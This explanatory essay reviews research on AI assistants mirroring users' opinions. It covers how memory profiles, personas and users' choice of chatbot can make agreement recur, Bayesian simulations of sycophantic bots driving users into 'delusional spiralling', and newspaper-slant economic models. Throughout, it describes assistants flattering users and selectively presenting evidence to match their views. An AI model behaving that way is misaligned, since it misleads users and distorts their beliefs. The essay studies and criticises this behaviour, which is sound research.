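# How memory, personas and users' choice of chatbot affect whether AI assistants mirror opinions

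## What opinion-mirroring is and how an assistant learns a user's views

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Sycophancy is when an assistant agrees with or flatters a user more than the facts or the user's real interests warrant. Opinion-mirroring is a form of sycophancy in which the assistant's answer leans toward what the user already believes, whether through open agreement or only through framing and emphasis.

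An assistant that shifts its answer toward a user's opinion once has made a small error. The error matters more if it recurs every time that person returns, and current products make that possible. Many assistants store information about their users between conversations and accept standing instructions about how to answer. There are also enough assistants that people can compare them and choose one they like.

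The word "sycophancy" comes from the study of people, where it describes flattery used to gain something, as when a subordinate praises the boss. Language models have no career to advance, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie et al., 2025) attributes their sycophancy to training data, optimization objectives and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy. The paper also distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, in which answers have no basis in reality or in the available data. A sycophantic answer can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it puts first and what it leaves out. A chat with an assistant also usually has no witnesses who could object to the flattery, as people in a meeting could.

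### Agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of sycophancy in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. One is agreement sycophancy, which means giving overly affirming answers. Suppose a man writes that he read his sister's diary because he was worried about her, and asks whether he did anything wrong. An assistant shows agreement sycophancy if it praises his concern and tells him he did nothing wrong.

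In perspective sycophancy, an answer describes things from the user's point of view. Suppose two people ask for a summary of the same immigration bill. The person whose earlier chats sounded conservative gets a summary that opens with illegal crossings, and the person whose chats sounded liberal gets one that opens with the rights of asylum seekers. Neither summary contains the words "you're right", and both may be factually accurate. An answer can also combine this kind of sycophancy with open agreement.

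Agreement sycophancy is the easier of the two to detect because answers to some questions can be checked against an outside judgment. Jain and colleagues borrow a method from Cheng and colleagues, who used posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether the writer behaved badly. Models affirmed the writer's conduct in 42% of cases where the forum's users had found it inappropriate. There is no such crowd judgment on how a neutral summary of an immigration bill should open, and Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when a shared perspective becomes excessive is a normative question.

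### When agreement is not a fault

Assistants are often right to agree with users. If a user says that human emissions are warming the planet, the assistant should confirm it. If a user who likes long, slow novels asks for something to read, the assistant should recommend that kind of book. Personalization, meaning any adjustment of answers to what the system knows about the individual user, is mostly harmless in this way. Sympathy is harmless too, because an assistant can recognise that someone is upset without endorsing their account of who was to blame.

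So a count of how often an assistant agrees with people says little. A more useful test is whether the answer changes with who asks, when the question itself gives no reason for it to change. To run it, a researcher puts one question to one model twice, once with information about the user in the input and once without. The answer without is the no-context baseline. (Models vary their wording from run to run, so in practice the comparison needs many runs or many questions.)

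The phrase "no reason for it to change" matters because some answers should depend on who is asking. The answer to "What should I cook tonight?" should, and so should the answer to "Would a higher minimum wage hurt my business?", but the answer to "Would a higher minimum wage cost jobs?" should not. An explanation for a teenager can reasonably use simpler words than one for an economist, but it should not reach a different conclusion or leave out inconvenient studies.

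The test detects whether an answer depends on who is asking, so an assistant that flatters everybody equally will pass it. The baseline may also have a slant, a consistent lean toward one political side, in which case an answer that moves away from it could be moving toward the truth. Whether an answer is wrong therefore has to be checked separately, where it can be checked at all.

### Training on human preferences

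A language model fresh from its first round of training merely continues text. To turn it into an assistant, a company typically shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Large numbers of these choices make up the preference data. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

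$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should pick each about half the time. If answer A leads by 2 points, they should pick it about 88% of the time. The company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods drop the reward model and fit the assistant directly to people's choices. Both approaches train the assistant to give the kinds of answers people picked, and people pick an answer for several reasons at once, which may include that they like being agreed with.

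If training rewards agreement to some degree (how much is an empirical question), the assistant learns a general habit of leaning toward whatever view the input reveals. It can learn this habit without information about any particular user. It learns a user's views after training, for example through a memory feature.

### How a memory feature works

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one chat to the next. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, are the same for every user, so anything specific to one person has to be in the text the model receives for that answer. A memory feature is software around the model that saves text about the user and later adds it to the model's input. It works in four steps.

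A memory system has to extract the remarks worth keeping. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process of the same name in April 2025, which draws on many past chats and picks up context that nobody asked it to keep.

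Users seem to choose little of what an assistant remembers about them. *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from eighty ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries unprompted. They covered goals, intentions and beliefs as well as plain facts, and 28% included information that European data-protection law classes as sensitive. The entries date from the period of GPT-4o, an older model, so the percentages may not hold for the present system.

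**Storage.** What the system keeps takes one of three forms, and products often combine them:

- Saved facts are short separate entries. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example.
- A summary profile is a running description of the person, which the system rewrites as new chats come in.
- Search over past chats involves no distilling at all. The old conversations stay as they are, and the system looks things up in them.

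In most of the research, a memory profile is a summary of a user's views and facts about them, which is stored and added to the model's input in later conversations.

**Retrieval.** The system then selects what to use for the question. It can include a short profile in full. Claude's older memory did this, rebuilding a summary every 24 hours and supplying it to every new conversation outside a project. ChatGPT looks for past context only when that is likely to improve the response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. To search old chats, Claude uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages that match the request and gives them to the model.

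The system inserts the selected text into the model's input along with the new question. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* compares this to custom instructions, the standing guidance that a user types into the settings, and says relevant information from past conversations may be added to new ones in the same way. The model then predicts an answer from the whole input, which might include the note "opposes the wage rise" a few lines from a question about wages. Insertion doesn't mark "doesn't own a car" as relevant to a question about weekend trips, or "votes Republican" as irrelevant to a question about tariffs. The model has to learn that distinction in training, or a filter has to control what the system stores and retrieves.

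How an assistant stores information about a user probably affects what kind of mirroring can follow. A saved fact such as "owns a café" contains no opinion, although a model may infer one. A summary profile can turn scattered remarks into a trait such as "sceptical of regulation", which can then affect answers on subjects the user has never raised. Search retrieves the user's own words, mostly on the current topic.

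Du and colleagues describe AI sycophancy as mostly reactive, appearing once the user has made a stance or feeling explicit. With memory, the user may have done that months earlier. A memory profile puts the stance in the opening input every time, which may make agreement more likely. Fanous and colleagues, whose work Jain and colleagues review, found that models agreed more often when the user's stance was part of the opening prompt than when the user objected after a first answer.

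### What the products offered in late 2026

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Its "improved memory" continually updates a broad summary, which users can read and correct. Some users can switch back to the older list of separate entries. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported in June 2026 that the feature was launching first for paying users in the United States, with free accounts to follow.

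OpenAI does not state in its current help article whether memory is on by default for personal accounts, so the evidence comes from reports on the 2025 rollout. The technology site BGR reported that saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that the use of past chats switched on automatically for anyone with memory enabled, except in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where users saw a prompt first.

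OpenAI promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) to steer the system away from proactively remembering sensitive information such as health details. That promise does not mention political opinions, and the 28% figure from the study of real memory entries suggests that the steering was only partly effective.

OpenAI's evaluations of the 2026 system check whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences (such as suggesting vegetarian recipes to a vegetarian) and keeps up with the passage of time. These are sensible checks, but a system could do well on all three while giving conservatives and liberals different accounts of the same tax bill.

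Claude's memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Since August 2026, Claude has saved separate topics during a chat instead of summarizing afterwards. By default, it does not store information about politics, religious beliefs, health or similar subjects. Users can opt in, and Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude will notify them each time it saves such information.

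Of the product policies described here, this one bears most directly on opinion-mirroring, but it has gaps. It still allows information about a user's job and projects, and a person's job is some evidence of their politics. Paid plans also include a separate function that searches past chats. It covers every chat outside a project except incognito ones, so an old political argument can come back into the input if the user asks Claude to find it.

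Gemini's memory of past chats is also on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and Google says the same for Canada. Connecting Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube is optional and, as of August 2026, unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. Declining to connect them doesn't turn off memory of past chats, which Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* found still enabled after the user pressed "Not now". Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* reports that Google later began showing some users an editable, bulleted summary of what Gemini has stored about their background, relationships, work and interests.

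Meta AI can draw on information about a user without any previous chat. Jain and colleagues note that its app tailors answers with data from the user's activity on Facebook and Instagram.

### Three routes to repeated agreement

Memory is one way an assistant can keep agreeing with a user from session to session. Users can also configure an assistant to agree with them, or choose one that already does. Ruth, an imagined café owner, employs nine people and believes that a higher minimum wage would force her to cut shifts. On three days in one week she types the same question, "Would raising the state minimum wage cost jobs?" Suppose the cautious baseline answer, given without any context about the user, is that economists disagree, that much depends on the size of the rise and on local pay, and that there are studies on each side.

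On Monday she uses an assistant with memory. In the spring it helped her write to her state representative, and the system stored a note: café owner, opposes minimum-wage increase. Her question mentions none of this. The note goes into the input anyway, and the answer opens with the thin margins of small restaurants, describes several studies that found job losses, and gives the contrary research half a sentence at the end. (Claude's default settings should keep her opinion out of memory. They could well keep the café.)

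On Wednesday she uses an assistant with memory switched off. When she signed up, she wrote standing instructions telling it to be a plain-spoken adviser to small businesses and to leave out the liberal side of things. Instructions like these give the assistant a persona, meaning a character or tone that it keeps across conversations. Its answer leans much the same way as Monday's, but this time she had asked for that slant.

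Companies regard some of this as a feature. CJR quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that ChatGPT should start from a middle position and let users push it a long way, to "super woke" or to conservative. Ruth is surely entitled to a plain-spoken adviser, but it is less obvious that an instruction about political sides should change what she learns about jobs, since the evidence on employment is the same whatever her settings.

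On Friday she tries a chatbot that a friend in the restaurant trade recommended because it "talks sense" about the economy. It has no information about her or instructions from her. It gives every user answers on labour policy that lean against regulation. She likes these answers and keeps using it. Psychologists call the tendency to choose sources that agree with us selective exposure.

Testing whether an answer changes with who asks works well for Monday and Wednesday, because a researcher can delete the stored note or the instructions, ask the question again and compare the answers. The test finds no difference on Friday, because a union organiser who typed the same words into the same chatbot would get the same answer. That chatbot may have a slant without being sycophantic toward anyone. Ruth still hears her own opinion back because the product matches the people who pick it. To detect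 that match, a researcher has to compare several chatbots and find out who uses each one.

The three routes can also combine. If Ruth picked the congenial chatbot, wrote instructions for it and let its memory fill up, switching off the memory would remove only one of the three influences. She would also have trouble noticing any of them, because no assistant shows the answer it would have given without context about her. Memory would be the easiest to notice, since ChatGPT can list below a response the memories and past chats that contributed to it, although OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor.

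## Models of what repeated agreement does to a person's beliefs

Ruth's slanted answer on Monday is one of many she will read that year. Their combined effect on her opinion depends on how she weighs evidence, and theorists usually start with a person who weighs it perfectly. If even that person reaches the wrong conclusion, carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

Bayes' rule describes how such a person revises a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 60% is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When evidence arrives,

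$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a study would find job losses 60% of the time if higher minimum wages reduce employment, and 40% of the time if they don't. Reading about a study that finds losses multiplies Ruth's odds by 1.5 and raises her belief from 60% to 69%. If she then reads about one that finds no losses, her odds are divided by 1.5 and she returns to 60%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each study moves her log odds up or down by the same amount.

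The ratio also depends on how the evidence reached her. If someone drew the study at random from the research, the ratio is the full 1.5. But if that person would have found her a study showing job losses whatever the research looked like, she was equally likely to receive one whether or not the claim was true. The ratio is then 1, and she shouldn't change her belief at all. A user who mistakes selected evidence for a random draw will change her belief more than she should.

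### Examples picked to fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a rational user who holds a hypothesis $h^*$. The assistant supplies examples typical of $h^*$, and the user mistakes them for examples typical of the world. The user grows increasingly confident in $h^*$ without getting any closer to the truth.

The reason fits in one line. Let $h$ be any rival hypothesis and $d$ an example. If the assistant draws examples from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the average change in the log odds of $h^*$ against $h$ is

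$$\sum_d p(d \mid h^*) \log \frac{p(d \mid h^*)}{p(d \mid h)} \geq 0$$

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two hypotheses predict the same examples. So each example, on average, favours the user's hypothesis over every rival, including the true one. The user learns nothing about the true state of the world because it does not appear in the formula.

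Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a version of a classic puzzle. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which repeats the puzzle with language models, reports that 6 of his 29 participants announced the right rule at the first attempt and 21 eventually found it. People who tried triples that did not fit their own guess tended to do better.

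In the new version, the rule was "even numbers", and 557 participants tried to work it out with AI agents that gave different kinds of feedback. Participants rated how likely their current guess was to be right. The table shows how these ratings changed from the first round to the third in four of the five conditions.

| What the agent did | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Followed a prompt to confirm the participant's guess | +9.5 |
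| Behaved as an unmodified GPT model | +5.4 |
| Followed a prompt to disconfirm the guess | −20.6 |
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | −56.8 |

Only 5.9% of the people who used the unmodified model found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, but can tell from 40-6-18 that the guess is too narrow. The unmodified model behaved much like the one told to confirm guesses. The difference in confidence between the two groups was not statistically significant, and it fell within the pre-set margin of about 11 points in an equivalence test.

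The experiment supports the theory's claim about discovery, where the gap is large, better than its claim about confidence. Confidence rose with the unmodified model, but the effect was small (a standardised effect of 0.24). Most of the contrast in the table comes from how far confidence fell among people who met surprising examples, so the harm in this task was mainly that mistaken beliefs went uncorrected.

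The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because people tend to guess a rule narrower than the true one. If the true rule had been narrower than the guess, every valid example would have fitted the guess anyway, and picking examples to please the user would have filtered nothing out. Batista and Griffiths point out that the task is abstract and the stakes are low. Political beliefs may be harder to shift, or models may be more likely to avoid offence on political topics. The researchers also cannot tell why the unmodified model behaved as it did. It may have learned in training that agreement gets better ratings, or it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

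### A simulated chatbot that agrees

A more elaborate model follows a conversation round by round. It describes "delusional spiralling", in which long chatbot conversations leave someone very confident of something outlandish. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, which documents such cases, had counted almost 300.

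The simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no fact, say whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In truth they are safe. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately receives two data points, each of which points toward the truth 60% of the time.
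3. The bot reports one of them. With probability $\pi$ it answers sycophantically, choosing whatever claim most raises her belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks a data point at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The bot supports whichever view the user voices in each round and does not aim to persuade her of anything. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Each message shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches that level after receiving twelve more messages for the falsehood than against it.

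They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of $\pi$. With an impartial bot, spirals almost never happened. The rate was already significantly higher at $\pi = 0.1$. At $\pi = 1$, half of all conversations spiraled, because the bot's reports no longer depended on the facts and the user's early remarks decided the outcome. As a rough guide to real systems, the paper cites Fanous and colleagues' estimate of 50% to 70%. A comparison bot that made random false claims, unrelated to the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer at every level.

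Restricting the bot to true data points reduced the number of spirals without eliminating them. A randomly chosen true data point favours the false view 40% of the time, but a bot that can choose between two will find at least one favouring it 64% of the time ($1 - 0.6^2$). Feedback adds to this effect, because the bot supports the falsehood more often as the user becomes surer of it. Simple arithmetic on the paper's settings shows that when $\pi$ is 0.5, the truthful bot's messages support the falsehood more often than not once the user is 92% sure of it. For the bot that can make things up, the threshold is 60%. A ban on false claims therefore helps a good deal, but it won't rescue a user who is already convinced of the falsehood.

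The next simulated user suspects sycophancy. She begins with every value of $\pi$ equally likely and learns about the bot and the vaccines at the same time. If the answers keep following her remarks, she infers a high $\pi$ and gives them less weight. Spirals became much rarer. They still happened significantly more often than with an impartial bot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, but became less frequent as $\pi$ rose above about 0.6, where the flattery is easy to spot. Truthful flattery was harder for her to detect. With this user, the truth-only bot caused more spirals than the bot that could invent claims, probably because selected facts leave less statistical evidence of sycophancy.

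Bayes' rule keeps the effect on the informed user small, however. A reasoner who starts at 50% with a correct model of the bot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The figure of one half applies to a user who updates her beliefs correctly but has the wrong model of the bot. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is fair, but the size of the effect still depends heavily on whether real users resemble the trusting simulated user or the suspicious one.

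Other models add more feedback loops. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes one by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, which makes spirals faster. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a model to real chat logs with delusional content and separates how much each party influences the other from how much each party's earlier messages influence its own later ones. The bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation never builds on its own earlier claims, so the simulation may understate spirals in that respect.

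### Ten sessions with and without memory

The simulated bot responds only to what the user has just said, whereas an assistant with a memory profile can also respond to what she said months ago. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much difference memory could make.

Ruth is 60% sure that a higher minimum wage would cost jobs, so her odds are 1.5. Over several months she has ten sessions that touch on the subject. In a mirrored session she gets one more point in support of her view, which multiplies her odds by 1.5. In a neutral session the point is as likely to go against her view as to support it, so on average neutral sessions leave her log odds unchanged.

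Suppose the assistant mirrors her only when she states her view, which she does in three of the ten sessions. Then

$$1.5 \times 1.5^{3} \approx 5.1, \text{ a belief of about } 84\%$$

Now suppose that memory supplies her view every time, and the assistant mirrors it in all ten:

$$1.5 \times 1.5^{10} \approx 86.5, \text{ a belief of about } 99\%$$

A union organiser who began at 40% and got the same treatment would end at about 1%. The two started fairly close together, but each would now think the other's view almost impossible.

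Each mirrored session has the same effect with or without memory, a factor of 1.5. Memory matters because it makes the errors in separate sessions lean the same way. If an assistant erred at random, ten errors would typically leave Ruth about three steps (the square root of ten) from where she began, with up and down equally likely. Ten errors in one direction would leave her ten steps away. After a hundred errors, she would typically be ten steps away if they were random and a hundred if they all went the same way.

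*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that memory systems can add to this lean. It traces sycophancy mainly to software that saves users' misconceptions and drops the context that would correct them. A fixed persona or a congenial chatbot would correlate the errors just as much.

Ruth reaches 99% only if she treats the ten sessions as ten separate pieces of evidence, when all ten go back to a single note about her own opinion. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes it as a type of double-counting. If every session repeats the same point about thin restaurant margins and Ruth counts it once, she ends at 69%. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people double-counted, though individuals differed considerably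 and the complexity of the problem played a large part. A repeat is presumably harder to spot when it is worded differently and comes three weeks later.

The same mistake is central to a model by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They measure overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, however capable the AI. The paper is about doctors using AI rather than about flattery, but a mirrored opinion comes close to complete overlap because the assistant derives it from the user.

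### How real users may differ from simulated ones

All of these results depend on what users do with agreement once they have it. They may discount it. Suppose Ruth knows that her assistant mirrors her half the time and otherwise reports a study at random. A supporting point should then multiply her odds by only

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 1.14$$

while a point against her keeps its full weight, since mirroring would never have produced it. Ten supporting points in a row would take her to 85% instead of 99%.

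Some people do discount agreement in this way. In Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), several participants found an over-agreeable agent disingenuous and trusted it less, though another thought it fine for an AI to adjust to a user with valid arguments. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found loss of trust in about 1.3% of the discussions it analysed and positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour in about 10%, but those figures describe only people who chose to write about the subject. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found the opposite of discounting in a controlled comparison, where participants trusted the sycophantic model more.

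Warning people that a chatbot may validate them even when they are wrong seems to change their opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of themselves. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner with this warning throughout the chat. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot and made people less likely to want to return to it, but it did not significantly reduce their belief that they had been in the right.

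That result supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The team had decided beforehand that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.15 standard deviations, and the confidence interval for the sycophancy warning's effect on how right people thought they were includes reductions of up to 0.19, so the warning could still have a modest benefit. Torres and Allan Brooks, another man whose case Chandra and colleagues discuss, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

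The models leave out other sources of information. *Teacher Knows It Best* criticises earlier work for this and adds a network of other people to test whether a few well-connected sceptics can stop a delusion from spreading. In Ruth's case, five equally strong points against her view, from a newspaper or a brother-in-law, would lower her confidence from 99% to 92%, and ten would return it to 60%. This protects her only if she keeps listening to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that after one conversation, users of a sycophantic AI felt somewhat more strongly than users of a neutral one that they had already discussed the matter enough. Over three weeks, however, they spent no less time with others.

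Answers that agree with a user also usually contain other information. A slanted answer about wages may still mention a study Ruth had never heard of, and even a brief mention of contrary research is evidence. In at least one experiment, chatbot advice moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, which no model of pure mirroring would predict. A mirrored session could therefore be worth much less than 1.5. Supporting points that are both new and persuasive must also eventually run out.

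The closest thing to a direct test of repetition comes from the same project by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks. These participants felt more understood by the AI over time. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and users of the sycophantic version ended up no more certain than users of the neutral one.

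This counts against the idea that repeated agreement makes people surer of themselves in general. It is weaker evidence about Ruth, because participants chose from sixteen personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the agreement they received did not necessarily build up around a single belief. The researchers also reset the chat history after each conversation. Testing the ten-session prediction would take an experiment that kept people on one disputed question for weeks and switched memory on for only half of them.

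## Economic models of companies competing for users who like agreement

The simulated chatbots described so far agree with the user because a researcher programmed them to. A company, however, chooses how its chatbot behaves based on what its customers like and what its rivals offer. Economists studied the same problem for newspapers in the early 2000s, and two of their models apply closely to assistants. In one, readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed; in the other, they want only the truth, but newspapers still slant the news.

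### Readers who enjoy confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, define slanting as selecting details that favour one side. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, two newspapers can slant the story in opposite directions without printing anything false. One runs a headline about recession fears, gives the 6.3% without the earlier figure, and quotes a gloomy economist. The other predicts a turnaround, reports a rise of "just 0.2 percent" without giving the rate itself, and quotes a cheerful stock strategist.

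In the model, the evidence is a number $d$ and the reader's belief is a number $b$. The newspaper chooses a slant $s$ and prints $d + s$. A reader who pays the price $P$ gets

$$U = \bar{u} - \chi s^2 - \phi\,(d + s - b)^2 - P$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the basic value of having news. The term with $\chi$ is her dislike of slanted reporting, which takes effort to see through. The term with $\phi$ is her dislike of news that clashes with what she believes. The slant that pleases her most is

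$$s = \frac{\phi}{\phi + \chi}\,(b - d)$$

so the printed story falls somewhere between the evidence and her belief. If $\phi$ is zero, the slant disappears and the newspaper passes on what it knows. If $\phi$ is positive, even a reader whose starting belief is accurate gets some slant. She doesn't enjoy changing her mind, so the newspaper plays down evidence that would surprise her.

When all readers share a belief, as people in one country may about a foreign rival, two competing newspapers charge less than a monopolist would but slant their stories exactly as far. Neither gains by being more accurate, because that would please every reader less.

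When readers' beliefs differ, competition makes the slant worse. A monopolist with a single newspaper aims at the middle of its audience. Two rivals divide the audience between them, and each slants toward a point one and a half times as far from the middle as its most extreme reader. They move apart because similar newspapers would have to cut prices to win the readers in between, and both would earn less.

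That last result probably doesn't carry over to free chatbots. In the model, a newspaper can charge more if it moves its slant away from the middle, but it wins more readers if it moves toward the middle. If the price is fixed at zero, only the incentive to win readers remains, and two rivals with one slant each would both move toward the middle. The model therefore gives less reason to expect partisan free products than partisan subscription products.

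### A separate slant for every user

A newspaper prints the same edition for all its readers. Mullainathan and Shleifer remark in a footnote that a monopolist able to run two newspapers would make them different to suit readers' tastes. Unlike competing newspapers, though, neither would take a position more extreme than those of its most extreme readers. An assistant with memory can tailor its content much more finely, to each user.

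An example with invented numbers shows what follows. The evidence sits at 0, and a user's view $v$ lies somewhere between −1 and 1. An answer with slant $s$ costs her

$$0.5\,(s - v)^2 + s^2$$

which is the newspaper model with $\phi = 0.5$ and $\chi = 1$. The cost is lowest where its derivative, $(s - v) + 2s$, equals zero, so her preferred slant is $v/3$. She wants an answer a third of the way toward her own opinion.

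Suppose three users have views of −1, 0 and 1. If they must all receive the same answer, their combined cost is $4.5s^2 + 1$, which is smallest at $s = 0$. The company therefore gives everyone the unslanted answer, and the two outer users bear a cost of 0.5 each. Then the company adds memory, while no rival enters the market and no user switches products. The outer users now get answers slanted by a third toward their own views, and each one's cost drops to about 0.33. By their own measure they are better off, because they have traded some accuracy for more agreement.

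The table compares this with the newspaper results, using the same weights and an audience spread evenly from −1 to 1.

| What is on offer | Slant for a user at −1 | Slant for a user at 0.3 | Slant for a user at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product without memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rival paid products without memory | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One product with memory | −0.33 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

Products with memory slant their answers more than a single common product does, but less than a pair of partisan products, especially for moderates. The user at 0.3 gets an answer slanted to 0.5 from the nearest partisan product, well past her own opinion, but only to 0.1 from the product with memory. Memory therefore adds slant if most people would otherwise use one general-purpose assistant, but may reduce it if they would otherwise sort themselves into political camps.

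Adding a second company with memory would not reduce the slant. Memory makes each user a separate audience with a single belief, and in the newspaper model, rivals serving such an audience slant as much as a monopolist would. They would compete by charging Ruth less for the same slanted answer about wages.

These predictions depend on $\phi$, the taste for confirmation, and researchers disagree about how large it is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* argues that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that their participants did not prefer greater sycophancy. If $\phi$ is close to zero, the example above predicts almost no slant, with or without memory, while the other newspaper model would still predict some.

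### Users who want only accuracy

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias And Reputation*, assume that people care only about the quality of their information but can't observe it directly. People therefore judge a source partly by whether its reports fit what they already think, which gives a company that wants to look reliable a reason to agree with them.

A small case, again with invented numbers, shows the size of the incentive. A user is 80% sure that R is true rather than L. She gives even odds that a source is perfect or that it is right only 60% of the time. From her point of view, a perfect source would report R 80% of the time. The weaker one would report R with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. If the report is R, her belief that the source is perfect becomes

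$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.56} \approx 59\%$$

and if the report is L, it becomes

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.44} \approx 31\%$$

The user has made no mistake and doesn't want flattery, but she still rates the source about 28 points higher if it agrees with her. This is because, given what she knows, a report of L is more likely to be an error.

A user who knew of this incentive would give agreement less credit. Suppose she knows that the weaker source sometimes reports R after finding evidence for L. The source will do this just often enough that neither report improves its standing. It then reports R 80% of the time, as often as a perfect source would, which requires misreporting about 55% of its findings for L. Her opinion of the source stays at 50% whatever it reports, so the source gains nothing, and she loses information because a report of R from the weaker source should now multiply her odds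 by about 1.13 instead of 1.5. This is the kind of outcome behind Gentzkow and Shapiro's conclusion that bias can leave everyone in the market worse off.

There is some evidence that people do judge sources this way. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) cites an experiment by Thaler (2024) in which people thought news that suited their politics was more likely to come from a truthful source. It is less clear how strongly this affects what they believe. The paper also cites a survey by Angelucci and Prat in which people had to pick true political news stories from false ones. Whether a story suited their party influenced their choices, but differences in social and economic background mattered up to ten times as much.

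If Gentzkow and Shapiro's mechanism applies to assistants, asking people whether they want flattery won't reveal much about whether they favor answers that agree with them. A rater who chooses between two answers about the minimum wage may want the better-informed one and still pick the one that matches her opinion. Preference data would then favor agreement even if every rater wanted accuracy.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered an experiment in May 2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, that could separate the two explanations. They planned to have 800 American adults rate AI answers that agreed or disagreed with their own. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. If people reward mistaken agreement even when they know it is mistaken, they have a taste for it, but if they reward it only when they are unsure, they are using agreement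 as a sign of quality. The researchers also planned to estimate whether giving models a person's demographics and chat history makes the models more or less sycophantic. The registration reports no results.

### Recent models of AI suppliers

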